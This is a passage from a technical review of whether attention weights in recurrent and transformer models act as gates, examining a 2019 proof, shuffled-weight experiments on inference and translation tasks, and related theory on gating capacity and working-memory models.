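| LSTM states | 10 | 81.7 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| LSTM states | 10,000 | 81.4 | 88.4 | 92.0 |

Both explanations seem to be right for film reviews. With plain word vectors, almost equal weights did as well on IMDB as moderately selective ones, so the task needs little selection. Attending to one word was barely better than guessing, at 55.5%. A well-chosen word would surely do better, but a softmax this sharp hardly learns which word to choose. With an LSTM, attending to one state worked nearly as well as attending to all of them. On the short sentences of SST, almost equal weights did 2.6 points worse than moderately selective ones with word vectors, so selection may help a little there.

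### Evidence from transformers

Transformers can also be insensitive to changes in their attention weights, although the 2019 proof does not cover them. Lopardo and colleagues review a study in which a transformer learned a language of nested brackets with high accuracy even though the attention pattern in one layer was almost random. They also discuss a study in which a transformer learning which words belong to the same topic came close to the best possible loss with uniform attention, because other parts of the network compensated.

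Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran a more selective test on Laya, a transformer with 421 million parameters that reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers. Each answer has a short name and a description, with a marker token in front. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name rather than the description in 66.9% of 320 cases. They then blocked each marker's attention to its own answer's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, and the rate fell to 16.2%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question or the text in the same layers had almost no effect.

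The size of the attention weights was correlated with these effects across groups of layers, but hardly at all across individual heads. For 13 groups of four layers, the average weight on the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking attention to them, although the groups overlapped. For the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the names and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01.

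When the names were in their proper places, blocking attention to them lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%. The descriptions supplied the same answer, so the test on ordinary questions didn't show that the model had been relying on the names. Khan and colleagues used synthetic questions and a single architecture, but the problem applies equally to the 2019 experiments. Many of the ordinary texts those classifiers read contained several cues to the same label, so a small loss of accuracy after shuffling can't show which cues a classifier had used before.

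## Tasks with two texts, and cross-attention

Changing a film-review classifier's attention weights usually lowers its accuracy by a few points. In some models that read two texts, the same change reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. Vashishth and colleagues link this difference to their proof that attention is a gate, which they say fails for two texts. They take the large losses as confirmation that attention is a gate when there is one text and something else when there are two. The proof as written does fail for two texts, but only if a gate is defined narrowly, and the largest losses have a simpler cause.

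### Where the proof stops

Their main two-text task is natural language inference. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. One recurrent encoder reads the premise x and another reads the hypothesis y. The attention layer scores each premise token as

eᵢ = cᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢˣ + W₂hʸ)

where hᵢˣ is the encoder's state at premise token i and hʸ is the final state for the hypothesis. After the softmax, the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢhᵢˣ goes to the classifier. In question answering, a passage takes the place of the premise and a question that of the hypothesis. In recurrent translation, the decoder's current state takes the place of hʸ, so the weights change with every output word. Cross-attention in a transformer has a separate query for each token of the second sequence. All of these fit one formula:

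outᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(Y, X) W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j of X, W maps xⱼ to a value (W is the identity in the recurrent models), and aᵢⱼ is the weight on that value for token i of Y.

The proof relied on the form h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), in which the signal and the gate depend only on X. With two texts, the attention weights also depend on Y, so the same premise X can produce different outputs when paired with different hypotheses Y. No function of X alone can do this, so the attention layer is not a gated linear unit acting on X.

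The two-text case differs only slightly from the one-text case, however. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) gives both models, and the two-text score has an extra term, W₂hʸ, inside the tanh. For any given hypothesis, this term is a constant vector, so it acts as a change to the layer's bias. The layer is then a one-text layer, and the same proof applies. The second text determines which gate function the layer applies to the first.

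The hypothesis has this influence only because of the tanh. Without the tanh, the hypothesis would add the same number, cᵀW₂hʸ, to every score, and the softmax would cancel it. Dot-product scores don't need a tanh, because the multiplication makes the second text's effect differ from word to word. The model in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses such scores to compare each word of one sentence with a single vector for the other sentence.

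Treating the pair (X, Y) as the input restores the original formula. In the general form, f can be any function of the input, including one that returns X and ignores Y, while g uses both. So whether the reduction fails depends on what counts as "the input".

Ordinary usage favours the wider definition, since the LSTM's forget gate also depends partly on something other than its signal. Translation models sometimes have context gates, which control how much the source sentence and the translation so far each influence the next word. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) cites work in which such gates improved both recurrent models and transformers. On the wider definition, cross-attention is still multiplication by an externally controlled gate, whose weights must sum to 1 as usual.

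### Hiding the hypothesis

Vashishth and colleagues altered the attention weights in two-text and translation models as they had for single texts. SNLI and MultiNLI are inference datasets. In CNN, the model fills in a blank using a news article, and in bAbI it answers questions about short artificial stories. The datasets for translation between English and German are Multi30k, which contains image descriptions, and News Commentary. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first five rows and BLEU for the last two, followed by the change in points.

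| Dataset | Original weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal in testing only | Shuffled in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
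| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

They say that these losses validate Proposition 4.1. But in the inference model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of premise states. Jain and Wallace, whose design they followed, describe it the same way. Since the premise states come from the premise alone, the hypothesis can affect the answer only through the weights, and making the weights equal removes the hypothesis from the computation.

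The way annotators created the data then determines the score. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) explains that each annotator received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The SNLI guidelines gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails that there are animals outdoors, leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch. With equal weights, the classifier receives the same vector for all three pairs, so it must give the same answer each time and gets exactly one right.

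This means an accuracy of about one third over a whole dataset. The models retrained with equal weights scored 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI, close to the 34.3% and 35.4% that Gururangan and colleagues report for always choosing the most common label.

The scores would probably have been much higher if the hypothesis had reached the classifier by another route. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI. Annotators' wording often reveals the label, for instance when they use negation in contradictions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% on SNLI for the same test with BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text.

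The 41.8-point loss therefore shows that the attention weights were the only channel for the hypothesis. They could still be gates, because fixing a gate's value also removes any information that reaches the output only through that gate.

The question-answering models have the same design, but they can still make educated guesses without the question. The answer to a CNN question is always one of the entities in the article, and the retrained model picked the right one 32.6% of the time. On the bAbI tasks, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%.

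### Do the weights explain more when there are two texts?

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights do reflect the model's reasoning in two-text tasks. Their best evidence comes from the annotators, who also judged whether the top-weighted words in bAbI examples were relevant. With the original weights, the model answered 98% of 100 examples correctly, and the annotators found the top words relevant in 98.5%. With shuffled weights, these figures fell to 24% and 22%. Accuracy fell far more than it did for film reviews.

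In the shuffled examples, the model was right about 43% of the time when the top words still happened to be relevant, compared with 19% for the rest. The first figure rests on only about 22 examples, but the difference suggests that the answer depended on where the weight fell. This isn't evidence against gating, because a gate that let through the sentence containing the answer would get the same ratings.

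Attention weights can also be harder to interpret when they are the classifier's only source of information about the hypothesis, because they must then convey everything it needs to know about that text. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", which in SNLI often indicates a contradiction. The model could learn to attend to whichever premise state the classifier associates with contradictions, even if the word at that position is irrelevant. A large weight would then encode a fact about the hypothesis and be poor evidence that the premise word matters. These experiments don't show that the models did this, but it would help on SNLI, since the classifier trained on hypotheses alone came within 9 points of the full model's 75.7%.

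Attention doesn't consistently agree better with other importance measures on two-text tasks either. Jain and Wallace found rank correlations between attention and gradients of 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI and 0.17 to 0.30 on bAbI, compared with 0.37 on IMDB. These low figures aren't strong evidence against the weights, because Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five other methods and found that all of them agreed less on two-text tasks. In recurrent models, the average correlation across methods fell from 0.42 for single texts to 0.23 for pairs. They suggest that importance rankings are less well defined for pairs. If two words together make a contradiction, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher.

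### Giving the second text another route

A fairer test of attention's contribution lets the hypothesis reach the classifier directly. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, had built such a model. Its hypothesis encoder starts from the final memory state of the premise encoder, so its last output, h_N, reflects both texts. The classifier receives

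h* = tanh(Wᵖr + Wˣh_N)

where r is the attention-weighted sum of premise states. The model scored 82.3% on SNLI with attention and 80.9% without it, a difference of 1.4 points. A somewhat larger model without attention reached 81.4%. Computing new attention weights for each word of the hypothesis raised accuracy to 83.5%, so attention did help, but the model could do most of the task without it.

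Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version of this model that kept the linked encoders. Equal weights reduced its accuracy from 78.1% to 33.9%, the same level as in the basic model. If h_N had still reached the classifier, retraining should have recovered an accuracy close to 80.9%. Their version therefore seems not to have passed h_N to the classifier, in which case its large drop in accuracy has the same explanation as the basic model's.

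Rocktäschel and colleagues had warned that the weights need careful interpretation when the model has the direct route, because it needn't rely only on what attention supplies. Without that route, the model has to use the weights, but the weights also have to carry the content of the hypothesis.

Neely and colleagues trained a recurrent model that applies attention to each text separately and gives the classifier both weighted sums, along with their difference and product. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on premise and hypothesis joined into one sequence. The table compares SNLI accuracy in these designs. The 2015 model is compared with a model that has no attention layer, and the others are compared with models that use equal weights in place of attention.

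| Model | Route from hypothesis to classifier | With attention | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic two-text model | attention weights only | 75.7 | 33.9 | −41.8 |
| Linked encoders, 2019 version | apparently attention weights only | 78.1 | 33.9 | −44.2 |
| Linked encoders, 2015 original | weights and h_N | 82.3 | 80.9 | −1.4 |
| Separate attention on each text | its own weighted sum | 80.7 | 80.4 | −0.3 |
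| DistilBERT, joined texts | part of the same sequence | 87.1 | 77.0 | −10.1 |

The loss of only 0.3 points shows that a recurrent model can handle this two-text task without selective attention. The result doesn't test externally controlled weights, because the weights on each text in that model don't depend on the other text, and Proposition 4.1 covers each attention layer. The 2015 model is a closer comparison because its weights do depend on the hypothesis. Removing them lowers its score by about as much as equal weights lower the scores of the one-text classifiers on SST.

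### Recurrent translation

Translation provides better evidence that attention's selectivity matters. With equal attention weights, the decoder still has the translation so far in its own state, but it receives the same average of the source states before every word. Even when Vashishth and colleagues trained models with equal weights, scores fell from 31.3 to 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k and from 12.6 to 3.9 on News Commentary. These losses reflect the value of drawing on different source words at different steps.

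Changing the weights only at test time lowered the Multi30k score to 1.9, but this exaggerates the effect on each word, because one mistake can spoil the words that follow. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) avoided this by changing the weights for one output word at a time and keeping the rest of the translation fixed. The model was a German-to-English LSTM. The table shows how often it still produced the same word, with separate figures for function words, such as "the" and "is", and content words.

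| Weights for one output word | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| All attention on the top source state | 71% | 83% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |

The weights did identify a source state that mattered for content words. Attending only to the top source state preserved 83% of these words, while removing it preserved only 15%. Function words depended less on the exact weights, which Moradi and colleagues attribute to the influence of the translation so far. At least one of the first three alterations preserved 68% of function words and 21% of content words. The figure was 94% for the end-of-sentence marker, so they advise against using attention weights to diagnose translations that stop too early.

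Softmax weights can't all be zero, so Moradi and colleagues had to impose the setting in the last row from outside. That setting preserved only commas, while equal weights preserved over half of the function words, so the decoder needed some information from the source even when it mattered little which words supplied it. Attention can't reduce the source's total weight, which may be why context gates improved translation models that already had attention.

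In transformers, too, the translation so far can influence the next word by more than one route. Voita and colleagues measured how much the source and the earlier output contributed to each word in English–French translation. Their method divides each prediction among the input tokens in shares that sum to 1. The source's share shrank as the translation grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. Cross-attention weights can't show this change because they only divide attention among the source tokens.

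### Inside a cross-attention head

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced how one cross-attention head sets its weights. Their small transformer has a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder. It reads a question and examples that define the question's symbols, then answers with a list of colours. In one prompt, A means red, B means blue, and the example "A S B = blue red" shows that S reverses the order. The question is B S A, so the answer is "red blue".

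For the first colour, the decoder's query indicates that the answer comes from the third position in the question. The encoder's key for "red" indicates that its symbol, A, is in that position. Because the two match, "red" gets a large weight, and its value carries the identity of the colour to the output. Across the test set, the head gave its largest weight to the next colour in the model's answer more than 90% of the time for each of the first three colours.

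Tang and colleagues then swapped the position information for A and B in the keys and left the queries unchanged. The head's attention moved from red to blue. So a match between information from the decoder and information from the encoder sets the multiplier, which scales separate content, the colour, as an externally controlled gate should. The experiment shows what directs the head's attention, but the swap didn't completely change the model's answers, because other heads do similar work.

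### Joining two texts into one

In the same model, the encoder reads the question and the examples as one sequence. A self-attention head in the encoder passes position information from the question to the matching symbols in the examples. This would require cross-attention if the question and the examples were separate inputs. BERT also reads a premise and a hypothesis as one sequence, with a marker between them.

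A little algebra shows what joining does to attention. Take the query of one hypothesis token, and let R_X and R_Y be the sums of the exponentials of its scores for the premise and hypothesis tokens. The head's output is then

out = m · (attention over X) + (1 − m) · (attention over Y)

m = R_X / (R_X + R_Y) = σ(ln R_X − ln R_Y)

where the weights in each bracket sum to 1 within their own text. The first bracket is ordinary cross-attention from the hypothesis to the premise. Joining the texts multiplies it by a sigmoid gate, m, which sets the balance between the premise and the hypothesis much as a context gate does between source and translation.

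Equal weights no longer hide the hypothesis in a joined model, because its tokens are part of the average. In the DistilBERT experiment of Neely and colleagues, equal weights lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on SNLI and from 77.9% to 59.9% on MultiNLI, but both scores remained far above the one third expected by chance. On single texts, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for IMDB and 1.9 for SST. The contrast that Vashishth and colleagues found between tasks with one text and tasks with two therefore remains in this transformer even when equal weights leave the second text available, though it is much smaller. It probably remains because inference often requires comparing particular words across the two sentences, and equal weights give every token the same average.

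Joining the two texts also removes the formal obstacle, because the queries, keys and values then come from one sequence and the weights are a function of a single input, as the proof requires. Vashishth and colleagues still exclude BERT because a self-attention layer computes its weights relative to a given token.

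## Whether the argument extends to self-attention in transformers

Vashishth and colleagues ran an experiment to support excluding transformers from their proof. They fine-tuned BERT on tasks with one text and with two, and trained the original transformer to translate between English and German. Then they shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text tasks, where the recurrent classifiers had lost much less. They say that altering the weights matters in transformers because Proposition 4.1 does not hold there.

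This explanation is doubtful, since large losses are compatible with gating too. The comparison is also uneven. A recurrent classifier has one attention layer on top of an encoder that has already mixed information across the words. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and attention is the only step in which its tokens exchange information. In the translation model, the largest losses came from shuffling the first step of the decoder and the cross-attention between encoder and decoder. Vashishth and colleagues note that this shuffling almost stops the flow of information from the source sentence, but gates that let through the wrong source words would have the same effect.

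### Averaged weights

A milder change lowers performance much less. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts, so that the fifth token, for example, gives the fourth the same weight whatever the words are. They did this in two sizes each of BERT and two related models, froze the models, and trained a small classifier on the token vectors from all layers. Performance fell by 8% on average across six tasks. Replacing the weights in only half of the heads, chosen for depending least on the input, lowered performance little or not at all.

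The table gives their scores for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, in MRPC to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in NER to find the names in a text. The CoLA score is a correlation, the SST-2 and MultiNLI scores are accuracies, and the rest are F1 scores.

| Attention weights | CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | MultiNLI | NER |
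|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Decreasing with distance | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| All zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Averaging preserves a head's tendency to attend to certain positions, which shuffling destroys. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on the marker tokens that BERT-style models add to a text. Some of the damage in the 2019 experiment may therefore come from losing these tendencies rather than from losing a selection suited to the particular text. However, the two experiments differ in other ways. Hassid and colleagues trained their classifier on the altered model, while Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a model already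 trained for its task.

The losses don't divide neatly between tasks with one text and tasks with two. The score on CoLA, which uses single sentences, fell by a third, far more than the score on MRPC, which uses sentence pairs.

A gate's value depends on the input, so a transformer head that mixes tokens in the same proportions for every text isn't gating, even though its formula is the same as any other head's. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, found that language models can do without input-dependent weights in many heads. Halfway through training, they selected the 25% of heads whose weights varied least between texts and fixed those weights near their averages. By the end of training, perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. In the smaller model,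 choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase. The other heads kept learning after the change and may have taken over some of the work, so the result doesn't show whether the replaced heads had been gating.

### One row at a time

For the heads whose weights do respond to the text, the 2019 proof can be repaired. Write sᵢⱼ for the score that token i's query gives token j's key. The head's output for token i is

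outᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(X) W xⱼ

This is the formula for cross-attention, with the weights aᵢⱼ now computed from X alone, so the obstacle that two separate texts posed doesn't arise. The identity from the earlier sections applies to each row:

aᵢⱼ = σ(sᵢⱼ − ln Rᵢⱼ)

Here Rᵢⱼ is the sum of the exponentials of token i's scores for all tokens other than j. For each token i, the head therefore multiplies a linear function of X by sigmoid gates computed from X, then adds the results. The same is true of the recurrent classifiers, whose gates must also sum to 1.

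The whole head, however, needs a separate set of gates for each row. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and −1. The first token's weights on these values are 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 0.8. The second token's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so its output is −0.6. A single gate on each value, followed by a sum, could produce only one of these outputs. Two tokens therefore need four gates, and n tokens need n².

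The general form h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)) can accommodate self-attention, since f may be any function of X. Here f can copy the table of values n times, once for each query token, and g can supply a different set of gates for each copy. The product then has the required form, and summing the gated values within each copy gives the head's outputs. Vashishth and colleagues object that the weights are relative to a given token. This does change the number of gates, but it isn't a reason to deny that the weights are gates.

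The 2019 formula survives as a component of self-attention. BERT, like many transformers, adds a learned constant vector b to every query, and

(qᵢ + b)·kⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ + b·kⱼ

The last term depends only on token j. Like the fixed vector c in the recurrent classifiers, it raises or lowers the token's score by the same amount for every query. The other term changes the score by different amounts for different queries. If that term were zero, all the rows of the attention matrix would be identical and the head would compute a single weighted average, as the classifiers do.

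*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) contains a lemma that relates ordinary one-token gates to attention weights. Suppose each value vⱼ has its own gate gⱼ, the same for every reader. Then

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Zᵢ Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼgⱼ and ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼgⱼ/Zᵢ. The new weights ãᵢⱼ again sum to 1, so a softmax could have produced them. It could not have produced the factor Zᵢ, which shrinks the whole output when the gates on the attended tokens are nearly closed. A softmax head can thus imitate the way one-token gates favour some tokens over others, but not the way they reduce the total.

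### What the second token adds

The dependence on two tokens is a larger departure from the 2019 proof than the number of gates. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, calculate exactly how a head's output for token r responds to a small change in the vector of token m:

∂outᵣ/∂xₘ = aᵣₘW + aᵣₘW(xₘ − μᵣ)(Mᵀxᵣ)ᵀ + [m = r] WΣᵣMᵀ

The matrix M combines the query and key matrices, so the score is xᵣᵀMxₘ. The vector μᵣ is the weighted average of the tokens that r attends to, and Σᵣ is their weighted covariance, which measures how much they differ. The bracket [m = r] equals 1 if the changed token is r and 0 otherwise.

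Each term describes one way the change can reach the output. Token m may pass on different content while its weight stays the same, which Do and Thai call value transport. Its key may match the reader's query better or worse, which changes its weight (key gating). If token m is the reader, the change alters its query and so redistributes its attention over all the tokens (query gating).

Differentiating the recurrent classifier's attention layer in the same way produces the value-transport and key-gating terms, with the slope of the score cᵀ tanh(Wh + b) in place of Mᵀxᵣ. It produces no query-gating term, because c is the same for every text. Self-attention therefore adds only the query-gating term to the case that the 2019 proof covers.

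This term has measurable effects in trained models. Do and Thai looked for small changes that would shrink in an attention layer if the attention weights stayed fixed, but that grow when the weights can respond. At one point in the 23rd layer of GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every change behaves this way. In a sample of such changes from four language models, with only two prompts per model, query gating was the most common cause of the reversal. Both gating terms vanish if all the attended tokens have identical vectors.

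Some tasks also require comparing two tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text has contained "Ms Okafor" and the current word is "Ms", the head attends to "Okafor" because it followed "Ms" earlier. A gate computed only from "Okafor" and its neighbours couldn't do this, because the right weight depends on the current word.

*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) proves a similar limit for diagonal state space models, which are recurrent networks that update each coordinate of their state separately. With a one-dimensional state, models whose gates depend only on the current input cannot solve induction tasks that models whose gates depend on the stored state can. In experiments with larger states, the input-gated models consistently failed, while the state-gated models reached high accuracy. For transformers, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for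 Sequence Modeling?* (2025) compares ordinary attention with attention whose weights are random and the same for every input. The ordinary models did better largely because the fixed-weight models could not form induction heads.

Attention weights can still count as gates. The successful mechanism in the state space models is a gate, and an LSTM's gates also depend on two sources, the current input and the network's previous output. But an LSTM adds the contributions from these sources before applying the sigmoid, whereas a transformer multiplies the query by the key. The same key can therefore raise a token's weight for one query and lower it for another.

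### When only one position is read

For classification, BERT uses only the final vector of [CLS], a marker token at the start of every text, so only the [CLS] row of each head in the last layer can affect the answer. Each of these heads has one relevant set of gates and produces one weighted sum, much like the attention layer of a recurrent classifier. The query varies from text to text because the earlier layers have brought information from the text into the [CLS] vector. But the query is still a function of the same input, so the repaired proof applies without copying rows.

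In the first layer, the [CLS] query is constant because the same marker always appears in the same position. The 2019 proof would apply almost unchanged to a transformer with a single attention layer that used only the [CLS] output, with a dot product replacing the tanh score.

BERT's earlier layers make this shortcut much less useful. For a text of 128 tokens, each head computes 128², or 16,384, weights. In the last layer of the smaller BERT, only 128 weights per head can influence the classification, or 1,536 across the layer's 12 heads. The 11 earlier layers have 2,162,688 weights, which can all matter because later layers use every token's vector. The single-row case covers less than 0.1% of the weights that can affect the classification, and the rest require the row-by-row version.

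Even that version describes only one layer at a time. A layer's gated output helps determine both the content and the gates of the next layer, so a stack of layers isn't one large gate of the same form. Each layer also adds its output to its input, so every token's content can reach the next layer without being gated.

### Output gating and synaptic gating

In *The Quarks of Attention* (2023), Baldi and Vershynin reach a similar conclusion by a more general route, counting the ways one part of a network can act on another. A standard artificial neuron sums its inputs, multiplied by connection weights, to get its activation, then applies a function to the activation to get its output. This gives three kinds of quantity: activations, outputs and connection weights. Each kind can act on any kind, including its own, by addition or multiplication, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible mechanisms.

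Baldi and Vershynin then assume that the controlling signal is always the output of some neuron, as it is in current networks, which leaves six mechanisms. They use "gating" only for the multiplicative ones and find that two of these are enough to describe attention in transformers.

In *output gating*, the output of neuron j multiplies the output of neuron i, and the product OᵢOⱼ goes to every neuron that i feeds. In *synaptic gating*, the output of neuron j multiplies the weight wₖᵢ of one connection, from neuron i to neuron k. Neuron k receives wₖᵢOᵢOⱼ in both cases, but synaptic gating leaves i's signals to all other neurons unchanged.

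Output gating and synaptic gating can each be replaced by the other. If neuron j gates the output of neuron i, it can instead gate every connection that leaves neuron i. If neuron j gates only the connection from neuron i to neuron k, that connection can be replaced by a twin of neuron i that copies its output and connects only to neuron k, and neuron j can gate the twin's output. The choice mainly affects the amount of wiring, since synaptic gating needs a separate controlling wire for each connection.

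A transformer head with n tokens and vectors of m coordinates uses both kinds:

1. It takes the dot product of every query with every key. Each coordinate of the key multiplies the matching coordinate of the query, which Baldi and Vershynin count as output gating. There are n² pairs and m products for each, so this step has mn² output gatings.
2. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights.
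3. The head adds up the values. They picture a connection of strength 1 from each value to each output, which the attention weight multiplies. This step has n² synaptic gatings.

With 128 tokens and 64 coordinates per vector, a head performs 1,048,576 output gatings in its dot products and 16,384 synaptic gatings, if each weighting of a whole value vector counts as one. If each coordinate is counted separately, there are also 1,048,576 synaptic gatings.

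*Foundations of Attention Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures*, a shorter version from 2022, adds that multiple heads repeat these steps. It also says that standard neurons would need about a dozen layers to reproduce one attention operation, because they can only multiply a signal by a fixed weight.

The construction also works in the opposite direction. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) describes a gated recurrent network with 100 hidden units that learned to imitate a softmax-free self-attention layer. The trained network accumulated products of keys and values, and its output gates and final layer together multiplied these by the current query. It computed the same function as the attention layer even on inputs unlike its training data.

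Both results concern the multiplications in attention. Baldi and Vershynin treat the softmax as a separate extension of the standard neuron, and the recurrent network's target had no softmax. The results therefore leave out the competition that the softmax creates between attention weights.

### What the capacity theorem counts

Baldi and Vershynin also measure how much gating adds to what a network can compute. They define the capacity of a type of network as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute as its parameters vary. This is also the number of bits needed to specify one of those functions.

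The simplest case is a threshold unit, which takes n inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if their weighted sum exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Earlier work showed that its capacity is n²(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. If a second threshold unit with the same inputs gates the first, the capacity becomes 2n²(1 + o(1)).

A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. One of the two it can't compute is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. But XOR is the product of two threshold functions, "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", so gating one threshold unit by another computes XOR without an extra layer.

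The factor of 2 is the largest possible, since the number of pairs of functions two units can compute is at most the product of the numbers each can compute. To show that gating reaches this limit, the proof uses one input as a switch. When the switch is off, the first unit computes its function of the other inputs and the second outputs 1, so their product equals the first function. When the switch is on, the first unit outputs 1 and the product equals the second function. The product therefore determines both functions, so different pairs of functions give different products. Using one input as the switch doesn't change the leading term.

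Gating doubles both the capacity and the number of parameters. The same result holds for synaptic gating when the second unit multiplies all of the first unit's connection weights, including its threshold.

The theorem concerns one unit gated by another, both with two possible outputs, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. It doesn't cover softmax attention, which has queries, keys and weights that sum to one. For transformers, Baldi and Vershynin give only a separate, much simpler bound, in which n is the number of tokens. If the values are fixed and each token's query and key have m binary coordinates each, there are 2ᵐⁿ possible sets of queries and as many sets of keys, so attention has a capacity of at most 2mn. The true capacity must be lower when m is greater than 1, because reordering the coordinates of all queries and keys in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

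### The price of a broad definition

If any product of two signals computed by the network counts as gating, then both self-attention and cross-attention in transformers are gating. Cross-attention takes its queries from another sequence, but this doesn't affect the classification. With n queries and n′ keys of dimension m, it uses mnn′ gatings to compute the query-key dot products and nn′ to weight the values. This definition therefore removes the contrast that Vashishth and colleagues drew between tasks with one text and tasks with two.

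Broad definitions of gating are older than the transformer. *Gated networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015) defines a gating connection as one that multiplies the outputs of at least two neurons. Researchers first used such networks to learn relationships between two sources, such as the pixels of two images. Gates in that tradition normally had two inputs, whereas Vashishth and colleagues treat a second input as a reason not to call attention a gate.

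Sigaud and colleagues also stress that gated networks are symmetric, which makes "gating" an awkward word for the query-key products. We could equally say that the key gates the query or that the query gates the key. Yang and Wang describe gating as controlling the flow of information without necessarily distorting its content. The query-key products don't fit this description well, because either factor can be negative and the head passes on neither the query nor the key, only a score for how well they match. The multiplication of values by attention weights fits much better, because each weight lies between 0 and 1 and scales a value without changing its direction. In this narrower sense, a head has n² gates, and the mn² query-key products are part of how it computes them.

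Even the narrower claim does little to explain what a particular head does, because it is equally true of an induction head, a head that always attends to the previous token, and a head that Li and colleagues could replace with a fixed pattern. These heads differ in which tokens get large weights and in what determines the weights, and one has to examine the trained model to learn either.

In *Attention as inference with third-order interactions*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, Fei and Pitkow proposed a definition of gating that seems more demanding. They define it as a three-way interaction in which one variable controls whether and how strongly two others are related, and they compare it to a transistor. An attention weight fits this definition because it controls how strongly a value influences an output.

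Fei and Pitkow's definition is still very broad, as their own example shows. The brightness of a pixel is roughly the reflectance of a surface times the light falling on it, so the light controls how strongly reflectance affects brightness. By the same reasoning, any unit that outputs the product of two signals takes part in a three-way interaction, with its output as the third variable. That includes every query-key product in a transformer. Fei and Pitkow tested their proposal on a statistical model of natural images, which reproduced how neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond to a pattern and its surroundings. They did not apply it to a trained transformer.

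## A small transformer trained on a working-memory task

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) looked for gates in the attention of a very small transformer. They trained it on a version of a task used to study human working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind and use them. After training, its attention scores controlled which items it could read later, much as gates do in models of the brain.

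### Gates in models of human working memory

Working memory has to keep some items stable while replacing others. *Frontostriatal* models explain this with circuits linking the prefrontal cortex, which holds the items, to the basal ganglia, deeper brain structures that control access to them. *Making working memory work* (2006) introduced one such model, and Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) describe its gates in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*. The input gate determines whether a new item enters memory and which group of neurons stores it, so each group serves as an address. The output gate selects the stored item that influences the next decision, and a response gate then selects the movement. An output gate is useful because not everything in working memory is relevant to behaviour at the same time, as Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014) point out in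 *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*.

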